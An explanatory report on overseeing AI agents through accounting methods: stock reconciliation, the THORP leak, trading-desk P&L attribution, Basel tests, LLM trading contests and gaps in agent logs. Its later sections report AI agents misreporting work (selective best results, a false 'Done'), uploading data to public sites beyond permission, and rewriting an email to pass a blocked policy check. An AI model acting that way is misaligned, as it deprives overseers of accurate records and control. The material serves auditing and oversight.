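The gap of ten is about 2.3 standard errors. If nothing were missing and the errors followed a bell curve, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.1% of the time. The chance that nothing is missing is a different figure, because it also depends on how often shirts go missing.

The overseer can choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and calculate the threshold for acting from it. The tests below are one-sided, so they detect missing shirts but not extra ones.

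| | 5% test | 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in standard errors | 1.64 | 3.09 |
| Threshold in blanks | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Does a gap of 10 raise an alarm? | Yes | No |
| Chance of detecting a true loss of 10 | 74% | 21% |
| Chance of detecting a true loss of 2 | 12% | 0.4% |

If the overseer tests every week and nothing is ever missing, the 5% test will raise two or three false alarms a year, and the 0.1% test about one every 19 years. Which test is better depends on what the overseer does after an alarm. A recount takes only a few minutes, so the 5% test is strict enough to prompt one. The overseer should want stronger evidence before shutting down the agent or accusing an employee of theft.

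An error-free recount of the closing stock would reduce the standard error to 3.2 and the stricter threshold to 9.8. If the recount confirmed the gap of ten, the gap would then exceed that threshold. The error in the opening count would remain, because nobody can now recount what was on the shelf last Monday.

Small, repeated losses are much harder to detect. If two blanks disappear every week, the 5% test will raise an alarm in only about one week in eight. Over a year the shop would lose 104 blanks, worth $416. Someone who knew the threshold could take few enough each week to stay below it.

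Adding up the weekly gaps makes such losses easier to detect. Each count between the first and the last is used as the end of one week and the start of the next, so its error cancels out of the total. After *n* weeks, the standard error of the total is √(18 + *n*), while the expected loss is 2*n*. The expected loss passes the 5% threshold after four weeks and the 0.1% threshold after eight. By the end of the year, it is more than 12 standard errors.

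Gaining this extra sensitivity means waiting longer. An overseer who tests the running total every week also has more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold must be somewhat higher. The formula assumes that errors in the records are independent from week to week. If the supplier's boxes are always two shirts short, the total will grow just as it would if someone were stealing shirts. A total of zero doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, because the unrecorded flows may form a loop.

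### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved spent nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, by Livens and Bodel, describes a leak there that went undetected for at least eight months. When a camera inspection found it on April 20, 2005, 83,000 liters of radioactive liquid containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium had escaped from a broken pipe. The liquid had stayed inside a sealed cell, and nobody was injured.

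THORP's accountants compared the nuclear material that arrived in spent fuel with the amount that the plant recovered. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine that reported on the operator's inquiry, the normal tolerance was 0.45% in either direction. For every 100 tonnes of material, a loss of up to 450 kilograms would therefore have looked normal. The leak affected three campaigns, as the plant called its processing runs:

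| Date of result | Campaign | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2004 | July to August 2004 | 0.59% |
| March 17, 2005 | September 2004 to January 2005 | 3% |
| April 13, 2005 | July to August 2004 (final result) | 3.9% |
| April 14, 2005 | January to February 2005 | 9% |

According to the Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), the result of 0.59% was only slightly outside the tolerance and didn't worry the staff responsible for the accounts. The 3% result was almost seven times the tolerance, and an independent check confirmed it. But the staff assumed that someone had made an error in the complicated calculation, and the plant kept running. Early figures for the next campaign showed no significant loss, which made a one-off error seem more likely. Operational managers learned of the concern only after the results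 of 3.9% and 9% arrived.

A 3% difference was too large to be ordinary measurement error, but it could still have been a mistake in the calculation, so checking the arithmetic was reasonable. Staff could have looked for a leak at the same time, because there was already evidence of one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, a summary of the regulator's report, describes samples from the sumps, the pits where any leaked liquid would collect. A sample from August 28, 2004, contained 50 grams of uranium per liter, although there should have been none. Two later samples also contained uranium. Nobody acted on any of the three, and the gauge that should have warned of rising liquid was not working properly.

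All the staff whom the operator's inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error rather than a leak. The plant was fairly new and built to high standards. In October 2006 a court fined the operator £500,000, and the plant didn't receive permission to restart until January 2007.

The accounts exposed the leak, although they were not designed to monitor the plant. Livens and Bodel explain that the accounts were meant to show that the UK was meeting its commitments to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Results could arrive more than a month after a campaign ended, which was acceptable for that purpose but slow for detecting a leak. The plant's safety plans had assumed that staff would discover a leak within days.

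On April 18, two days before the camera found the liquid, the accountants calculated that about 19 tonnes of uranium were missing, fairly close to the regulator's later figure of 22 tonnes. But the calculation could not show where the uranium was, so the staff had to go back to the sump samples and send a camera into the cell.

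## Explaining a change in value: how trading desks do it

Every evening, a trading desk's staff compare the value of its holdings with the previous day's and, like THORP's accountants, have to explain the difference. They work out which price movements, trades and costs produced it. Banks call this profit-and-loss attribution, or "P&L explain". Kidder Peabody's false profits came to light once someone did it properly. Banks usually give the job to a department that is independent of the traders.

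Tax investigators mostly want a total. Attribution divides that total into parts, which an overseer needs to distinguish an agent that trades well from one that happened to hold an asset when its price rose.

### One day's profit

The desk first revalues yesterday's position at today's prices, as if nobody had traded. It then adds the result of each new trade, measured from the trade price to the closing price, and subtracts fees and the cost of borrowed money:

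```
day's profit = yesterday's position × (today's close − yesterday's close)
             + new purchases × (today's close − purchase price)
             − fees and financing
             + unexplained profit
```

Suppose an agent holds 10 units of an asset that closed at $100 yesterday. Today it buys 5 more at $104 and pays a $3 fee. The price closes at $106. The 10 old units gained $6 each, or $60, and the 5 new ones gained $2 each, or $10. After the fee, the day's profit is $67. The cash log has only the purchase and the fee, which come to −$523.

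| | Yesterday's close | Today's close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | 15 × $106 = $1,590 | +$590 |
| Cash | $0 | −$523 | −$523 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,067 | +$67 |

If the agent had borrowed the $523 overnight at 7% a year, the desk would also subtract about 10 cents for financing.

The formula treats a sale as a purchase of a negative quantity. If the agent had sold 5 units at $104 instead, the old position would still have earned $60, and the sale would have contributed −$10, because the agent missed the last $2 of the rise on each unit sold. Desks also keep a separate line for corrections to earlier trades. If the broker's statement later shows that the fee was $5, the extra $2 goes on that line instead of reducing the next day's trading result.

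### Sensitivities and unexplained profit

Revaluation gives the combined effect of everything that moved in the market. To separate the causes, desks use sensitivities. A sensitivity is the change in a position's value when one market factor, such as a share price or an interest rate, moves by one unit. For a position with value V, the first-order formula is:

```
ΔV ≈ θ Δt + Σ sᵢ Δxᵢ
```

Here sᵢ is the sensitivity to factor i, Δxᵢ is how far that factor moved, and θ is the value the position gains or loses per day if nothing else changes. The agent's 10 units have only one sensitivity, which is 10, and that factor moved $6, so the formula gives exactly $60.

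It is less accurate for an option, which is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, because an option's sensitivity changes as the share price moves. The second-order formula corrects for this:

```
ΔV ≈ θ Δt + Σ sᵢ Δxᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ Δxᵢ Δxⱼ
```

The new coefficient cᵢⱼ measures how much the sensitivity to factor i changes when factor j moves by one unit. Suppose an agent holds an option to buy one share, and the share rises by $3 in a day. Traders name the three terms after Greek letters:

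| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (first-order effect of the share price) | 0.50 × $3 | +$1.50 |
| Gamma (second-order effect of the share price) | ½ × 0.04 × 3² | +$0.18 |
| Theta (one day passing) | −0.03 × 1 | −$0.03 |
| Explained profit | | $1.65 |
| Actual change in the option's price | | $1.85 |
| Unexplained profit | $1.85 − $1.65 | $0.20 |

Unexplained profit is the actual profit minus everything the desk can explain. It corresponds to the unexplained difference in the balance equation. Here, the desk left out expected volatility. Options become more valuable when traders expect larger price swings. If expected volatility rose by one percentage point that day and the option gains $0.20 per point, the rise accounts for all of the unexplained profit.

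A large unexplained profit may also come from a wrong price, an outdated sensitivity or an unrecorded trade. A small one is only weak evidence that the records are complete. Suppose the agent's log is missing a purchase of 5 units at $104. The counts of units and cash still give a profit of $67. The desk attributes $60 of it to the rise in price of the 10 units it knows about, which leaves $7 unexplained. That amount is small, even though the missing trade was worth $520, because the agent bought close to the day's final price. A quantity ledger would reveal the missing trade, since the agent holds 15 units and the log accounts for only 10.

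### The order of the changes

When two factors change at the same time, their separate effects depend on how the desk calculates them. Suppose an agent holds 100 foreign shares. The share price rises from 10 to 12 in the foreign currency, and the currency rises from $1.00 to $1.10. The holding's value rises from $1,000 to $1,320.

If the desk changes the price first, the price effect is 100 × 2 × 1.00 = $200, and the currency then adds 1,200 × 0.10 = $120. If it changes the currency first, the currency effect is 1,000 × 0.10 = $100, and the price then adds 100 × 2 × 1.10 = $220.

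| Method | Price effect | Currency effect | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | $200 | $120 | $0 |
| Currency first | $220 | $100 | $0 |
| Each change on its own | $200 | $100 | $20 |
| Average of the two orders | $210 | $110 | $0 |

The disputed $20 is the product of both changes, 100 × 2 × 0.10. It arises only because the agent earned a price gain in a currency that was also rising. The second-order formula includes it as a separate term.

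Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, measured how much the choice of method matters for a typical investment of a European insurer, a ten-year US corporate bond. They split each year's profit from 2003 to 2022 among interest rates, the exchange rate and the credit spread (the extra interest a company pays because it might default). When they changed each factor on its own, using quarterly steps, the unexplained part in 2020 was −2.4% of the bond's face value. Changing the factors one after another, keeping the earlier changes in place, left nothing unexplained, but the split then depended on which of the six possible orders they used. For 2022, again with quarterly steps, the exchange-rate effect differed by up to 1.9% of face value between orders.

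A poor choice of order can hide a risk altogether. In another of their examples, a European investor holds the S&P 500 share index through 2003, when it rose from 880 to 1,110 points and the dollar fell from 0.95 to 0.79 euros. The investor has hedged the opening value of 880 against a fall in the dollar, but not the gain of 230. If the currency changes first, its effect is zero, because the hedge still covers the whole holding. If the index changes first, the currency effect is a loss of 230 × 0.16 = 36.8 euros. An overseer who used only the currency-first order would conclude that an agent with this portfolio had no currency risk.

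The usual remedy is to average over all possible orders. Game theorists know the result as the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. With k factors, the share of factor i is:

```
φᵢ = Σ_S  |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!  ×  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

S is a set of factors that have already changed, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the value of the holding when those factors are at today's levels and the rest are at yesterday's. The bracket is the amount factor i adds when it changes next, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S change before factor i. In the example with two factors, each bracket has a weight of one half, which gives $210 and $110. Ten factors can change in 3,628,800 different orders, but the formula needs only 1,024 valuations because many orders share the same sets of changed factors.

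As *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains, each order in which the inputs can be changed accounts for the whole change in value, so the average across orders does too. Averaging also removes the arbitrary advantage that a single order can give one input. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example in which one order credits the first of two features with a portfolio's entire performance and the second with none.

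Even with averaging, the result depends on how often a desk does the calculation. Suppose the share price rose in the morning and the currency in the afternoon. A desk that ran the attribution at noon and again in the evening would attribute $200 to the share price and $120 to the currency, with no averaging needed because only one of them moved in each period. A desk that ran it once a day would get $210 and $110. Flaig and Junike found that their averaged currency effect for 2022 varied by 1.0% of face value between annual and daily steps, although monthly and daily steps always agreed to within 0.2%. They recommend averaging, with monthly or shorter steps. *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* (2022) discusses what happens as the steps shrink towards zero. An overseer who has only two snapshots a month apart can't shorten the steps, so the average is a convention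 used in place of the missing record of what moved when.

The average also depends on which factors the desk listed, and it doesn't show whether the agent took the currency risk on purpose.

### The Basel test

A bank's risk model may omit factors that affect a desk's profit, just as the option example omitted volatility. This worries regulators because some banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, requires each desk that uses its own model to compare two daily profit figures.

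To calculate the first figure, the hypothetical profit, the bank revalues the positions it held at the end of the previous day using today's market data and the same pricing models as for its reported profit. It ignores new trades and fees. In the example with 10 units, the hypothetical profit is $60. The second figure, the risk-theoretical profit, is what the risk model produces for the same positions from the factors it contains. If the model represented the asset by a market index that rose 5%, the risk-theoretical profit would be 5% of $1,000, or $50.

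The bank collects both figures for the most recent 250 trading days and calculates two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two figures agree when each is used to rank the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the two sets of figures without matching them by date. It is the largest gap, at any profit level, between the share of days at or below that level on one figure and the share on the other.

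Either statistic alone would miss some bad models. A model that halved every gain and loss would rank the days perfectly and have a correlation of 1, but if daily profits followed a bell curve around zero, its KS statistic would be about 0.16, a clear failure. A model that produced the right profits on the wrong days would have a KS statistic of zero but a poor correlation.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
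|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | No penalty from this test |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | | The desk keeps its model but pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the regulators' standardised approach |

A desk in the red zone can return to its own model only after it reaches the green zone and has passed backtesting over the previous 12 months. Backtesting counts the days on which a desk lost more than its model's risk estimate, which is the loss it should exceed on only 1% or 2.5% of days. The desk fails if it has more than 12 of these exceptions at the 1% level or more than 30 at the 2.5% level in a year. A day for which the bank can't calculate the profit or the risk estimate also counts as an exception. An overseer could apply the same rule to agents, counting a gap in the records against the agent instead of leaving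 it out of the average.

Banks objected strongly to an earlier version of the attribution test. *The P&L attribution mess*, a 2016 Risk.net article, reports their complaint that hedged portfolios could never pass. For example, if a desk gains $1,000,000 on its bonds and loses $990,000 on its hedges, the profit is $10,000, and a 1% error in the bond gain is as large as the whole profit. Banks also complained that their trading and risk systems took prices from different sources and at different times of day, so a desk might fail even if its model was good. A third dispute concerned valuation adjustments, which are corrections to prices that some banks make only once a month. Failing mattered because the industry estimated that the standardised approach would require between 2 and 6.2 times as much capital as the rules then in force, against 1.5 times for banks' own models.

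A regulatory source quoted in the article replied that the industry wanted a weaker test before it would invest in better systems, and questioned whether regulators had good data on the effect. The source was open to a more forgiving threshold at first, but thought leaving every adjustment out of the hypothetical profit went too far.

The current rules give the banks part of what they asked for. A bank may now use the same data sources and times of day for both figures if it documents and justifies the change. The hypothetical profit includes only adjustments that the bank updates daily. The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Final draft RTS on back-testing and PLA requirements* (2020) further limits these to adjustments that are also in the risk model, so that both figures cover the same things. But the banks did not get their main request. Most of those interviewed in 2016 wanted to calculate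 both profits with the trading desk's pricing models, and the rules still require the risk model's own valuations.

An overseer can't rely on this test to detect missing trades, because both profit figures start from the same recorded position and exclude the day's trades. A desk could stay in the green zone for a year even if its records missed trades every day.

### Which price to use

All of these calculations take the closing price as given, but that price depends on which valuation basis, or rule for turning quantities into money, the overseer chooses. The T-shirt shop's 20 unsold printed shirts, for example, have several defensible values. The table assumes that the price of a blank shirt has fallen to $3, and adds a hypothetical dealer who would buy all 20 printed shirts at once for $3 each.

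| Valuation basis | Per shirt | 20 shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $6.50 | $130 |
| Replacement cost | $5.50 | $110 |
| Sale proceeds, one shirt at a time | $12 | $240 |
| Sale proceeds, all at once | $3 | $60 |

Purchase cost is the right basis for checking what the agent did with the owner's money, and replacement cost is the right one for deciding how much insurance to buy. If the owner needs cash by Monday, only the last row matters. The $240 is based on the assumption that 20 more customers will come.

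The gap between quoted value and sale proceeds is small for heavily traded assets. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) simulates trading in the stock of large US companies. It estimates how far an order moves the price by multiplying the stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume would cost an extra 0.2%. The simulation caps orders at 1% of daily volume, so the rule offers little guidance for someone who holds a large part of an asset's total supply.

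An agent gave away such a holding in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent, a bot named Lobstar Wilde, a crypto wallet with $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply. According to ForkLog (2026), a user on X asked the bot for a small sum to treat a sick uncle, and the bot sent its entire holding of the token. One observer suggested that the bot had misread a number and sent 52.439 million tokens instead of 52,439.

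How much the bot lost depends almost entirely on the valuation basis:

| Valuation basis | Value of the tokens |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $0 |
| Quoted price when the bot sent them | About $250,000 |
| What the recipient received for them | About $40,000 |
| Quoted price when ForkLog published | $440,000 |

*AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* (Godbole, 2026) and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) both lead with a quoted value near the top of this range. The OECD's figure is $441,000. Godbole also gives the $40,000 figure, but with less certainty than ForkLog.

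The recipient got about 16% of the value quoted at the time of the transfer because the sale drove the price down. The $40,000 is therefore the best evidence of what the bot could have raised that day by selling everything at once. Selling slowly might have raised more, or the token might have become worthless first. The $440,000 quote, like the price of the shop's hypothetical tokens, doesn't show what the whole holding would fetch. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, makes the same objection to news reports that the Trump family gained $4 billion to $6 billion from a crypto project. The family could not yet sell its tokens, and selling many of them would have collapsed the price.

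An overseer keeping a quantity ledger can therefore record the quoted value and the estimated sale proceeds next to the count.

### Trading contests between language models

Several organisations now give language models money and rank them by what they have left. In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1 in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade six crypto assets for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

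| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the six lost about 30% of their money. Even the amounts are not entirely certain. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, but the balance above implies 59%.

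The ranking alone is poor evidence of skill. About a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated a trader that bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar borrowing, and found that it did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 47%. Then the market turned and all the models began to lose money, which suggests that much of their earlier gain had come from the market.

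Later contests went no better. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four more Alpha Arena competitions, in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks each. Overall, the models lost about a third of the capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Rankings also change between contests. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, had models trade currencies live. After six weeks, according to the university, Qwen was again ahead, with a gain of nearly 10%, but DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1%. General ability doesn't predict the results well either. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models in live markets for 50 days and found that a high score on a popular chatbot ranking did not imply better trading.

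To separate the market's contribution from the agent's, analysts compare the agent's daily returns with the market's:

```
agent's return − safe return = alpha + beta × (market return − safe return)
                             + effects of style + daily noise
```

The safe return is what cash earns. Beta is the agent's exposure to the market, and the style terms cover habits such as favouring small companies or recent winners. Alpha is the average return left after subtracting all of these, and it is the usual measure of skill. If cash earns 2%, the market returns 12% and an agent has a beta of 0.5, then cash and market exposure would give the agent 2% + 0.5 × (12% − 2%) = 7%. If the agent made 8%, its alpha would be 1%, ignoring style.

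Wang had the daily records needed for this calculation, which can't be done from final balances alone. In 91 runs, six small and mid-size models traded shares in 56 large US companies in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with each part of the return counted by its absolute size. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year.

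In 2022, in runs that hid company names and dates, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3.7% on average while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 18.6%. The model lost less because it held few stocks in a falling market. Its alpha was −3.0% a year, so its raw return alone would have given too favorable an impression. Wang also replaced each stock that an agent bought or sold with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected on average from agents with no skill.

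These findings don't rule out skill in any one agent. With a year of daily returns, the standard error of alpha was about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to distinguish its skill from luck. In a two-week contest with similar daily swings, the standard error would be about five times as large. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. The largest models might do better than the ones Wang tested.

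In a simulation, unlike a live contest, the agent may have information from the future. A model may remember what happened in 2020 or 2022 from its training. Imprecise time records can also leak later information. Wang tested a simple rule that trades on company news. When the simulation matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, partly because it traded at the market's close on news published later that evening. With exact publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade. An overseer whose action records have dates but no times could similarly credit an agent with profit it could not have made.

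An agent with a high share of market exposure can also have influenced the result, because it chose how much stock to hold. In the 2020 simulation, the agents sold during the crash and bought back late. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. The formula gives each run a single average beta, so the cost of such timing mostly ends up in alpha.

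The person who set up the agent makes some of these decisions. When Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions, to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The credit for that smaller fall belongs mainly to whoever wrote the rule.

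## What agent logs leave out

Wang could separate the agents' choices from the market's movements because the simulation recorded every trade and every day's balance. Outside a simulation, an overseer usually has only the log that the agent's harness writes. That log may omit details of an action, whole actions, or costs to others.

### Gaps within a run

A log can list every tool call and still omit the inputs and results. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database and leaves a log entry without the query or the data returned. An auditor would know that the agent had looked something up, but not whose records it had seen. If the shop's log were this bare, Monday's entry would contain only "place_order", and the overseer could not tell whether the agent had ordered 100 blanks or 1,000.

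A logged result can also be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports tests in which researchers interfered with the websites that agents used. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro requested a return on a shopping site, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status. An accurate log of that run would contain a success message for a return that had failed.

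Agent logs often leave out failed attempts. Nian and colleagues found that agent-monitoring tools rarely mark retries, approvals or fallbacks (the alternatives a program uses when its first choice fails) as separate stages. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or got around the check.

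An agent's log can omit replies that its harness refused. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends more than one, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, replies were lost for this reason or because of an invalid argument, yet every saved log looked complete. An overseer who estimated such a run's computing use from its log would leave out the refused replies.

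Leaving out failed attempts can also make a result look better than it is. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of AI research agents, cites an evaluation by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained without it. The transcripts show that they were aware of the practice, but someone who read only the submissions would have credited them with the whole improvement.

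When one agent passes work to another, the records may end up in different places. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. B's log shows the call but not that A started the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when several agents are involved, no single log contains the full chain of reasoning behind a decision, even if every agent logs its own actions well.

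An agent's records can be split up even within a single product. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had to merge the session records of sub-agents with the main transcript before they could measure what an agent had read. Claude Sonnet 5 used sub-agents in 61 of 100 runs without being told to. An overseer who opened only the main agent's record would often have missed part of the work and its cost.

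### Effects and costs outside the run

A log usually ends with the run, but the agent's effects may continue. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that carry information from one session to the next. A half-completed purchase, a login credential or a trigger (a condition that sets off a later action) can outlast a session. If the shop's agent placed a standing order for 100 blanks every Monday, this week's log would have one line about it. The next $400 would leave the account after the run had ended, without a new decision by the agent. Ding and colleagues found that the 435 works they reviewed focus more on how agents store and retrieve this carried-over information than on how anyone can control it or undo its effects.

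An agent's effects on outside systems are hard to trace even when the log includes the action that caused them. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent had already found the right data on its own machine but uploaded it without permission to a public text-sharing site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, a fault kept a group of agents from reading each other's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service, although their instructions allowed only local files. A log of the upload wouldn't show who downloaded the file or how many copies now exist. Testing the finished spreadsheet wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the spreadsheet could be correct.

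Agent logs also leave out some resources because someone other than the agent supplies them. Computing power is the most familiar example, but people's time is another. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) identify auditing afterwards, live monitoring and steering as the key practices of human oversight. All three take working hours, which tool calls don't record.

An agent can also cost its operator money by giving a customer wrong information. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a decided case about a loss from reliance on a chatbot's output. In the log, a wrong answer looks like any other, and the refund or compensation appears later in another department's accounts.

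Repairs to an agent's mistakes tend to come after the run that caused them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the main project and reported "Done." But the request concerned a contributor's separate copy. Someone still had to put the changes in the right place, and that work would not be in the log of the original run.

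Suppose the owner of the T-shirt shop spends two hours answering the agent's questions. The following week, the shop refunds four customers for misprinted shirts, which are worthless, and a programmer charges $60 to repair the agent's reordering script.

| | Where a record might exist | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Week's gain at cost, after computing | The reconciled accounts | +$150 |
| Owner's time, 2 hours at $25 | The owner's calendar | −$50 |
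| Refunds, 4 shirts at $12 | Next week's payments | −$48 |
| Repair of the script | The programmer's invoice | −$60 |
| **Result** | | **−$8** |

Counting the owner's two unpaid hours turns the gain into a small loss, although the agent's log for the week is the same. The shop is still $42 better off because it didn't pay for that time, but an owner deciding whether to keep the agent should count it.

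### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues call an agent system auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what it did, check whether it followed the rules and assign responsibility. They divide this requirement into five dimensions. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the shop.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
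|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | An order has no quantity |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Two rejected orders are missing |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | There is no field for the owner's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the sub-agent that paid, but not the agent that told it to |
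| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | The agent can edit old entries |

Action recoverability has two measures. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that have any record. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that survive, counting only actions that have a record.

The shop's log has three entries for business actions, namely the order, the payment to the printer and the sales. Each has five fields: the name of the tool, three arguments and the result. Removing fields and removing entries have different effects on the two measures:

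| | Action coverage | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 3/3 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Tool names only | 3/3 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Sales entry missing | 2/3 = 67% | 5/5 = 100% |

An overseer who has counted the cash and shirts would learn more from the log without the sales entry than from a list of tool names, although the log's coverage is lower. The log shows that the agent bought 100 blanks and paid for 60 to be printed, so the overseer can use the balances to work out how many shirts it sold and how many blanks were ruined. The list contains no quantities, so it leaves the loop in the shop's flows unresolved. Even the full log has no entry for the ten wet blanks, because both measures cover only the agent's actions.

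Lifecycle coverage has a similar weakness, because a log that covers nine stages out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure the length of the missing part. Counting a stage as missing requires knowing that it took place, and without markers for the start and end of each stage, an unrecorded stage looks the same as one that never happened.

They also prove a short proposition about missing fields:

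```
If rule π requires field f, and f is missing from every entry
in log L that could bear on π, then π(L) = undecidable.
```

Suppose the owner requires the agent to get approval for any order above $300. The agent placed a $400 order on Monday, but the log has no field for approvals, so the overseer can't tell whether the agent complied. The overseer also can't work out how many shirts the printer spoils, because the log has no field for the number that came back. A year of similar entries would not answer either question.

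The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of a required field, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a deep result. It is still important in practice because no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace. An owner therefore has to decide which questions matter before the agent starts work.

### How well the evidence supports the case

Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence, all from tools they built themselves. They first scanned six well-known open-source agent projects for security flaws. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

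This evidence is indirect, since a security flaw is not a gap in a log. The 617 findings may also include false alarms, as only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classified 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions broad access by design.

The evidence that good logging is practical is more direct. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and raised a false alarm on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

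For each call, Aegis records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. It records the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of agents and people behind it. The test results make speed a weak reason for keeping a bare log, but they don't show what it costs to store all these records or protect the personal data in them.

The last set of experiments dealt with logs that had already gone missing. Implicit execution tracing slightly shifts each agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a key. An auditor who has the keys can later search a finished text for these patterns. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the boundaries between the agents' passages and the order of the passages.

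The results were much weaker in a test that removed all agent identifiers. Agent-level accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method doesn't show which agents communicated with each other, whether they followed the rules or whether someone tampered with a record. In the shop, it might identify the agent that wrote "Sold 40 shirts this week", but it couldn't show whether the shop had sold 40 shirts. It works only if someone sets it up before the agents write anything.

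Nian and colleagues examined only open-source projects and have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Their experiments support the parts of the framework separately. So far, they argue only from definitions that the five dimensions together are enough for a sound verdict.

### The state behind an event

Even a complete list of actions may not explain a loss. Leung and colleagues distinguish reconstructing events from reconstructing the state in which they happened. That state includes the AI system's instructions, model version, memory, retrieved documents, tools, credentials and approvals, as well as the condition of the business it affected. Much of this changes while the agent works, so an investigator may not be able to find it afterwards.

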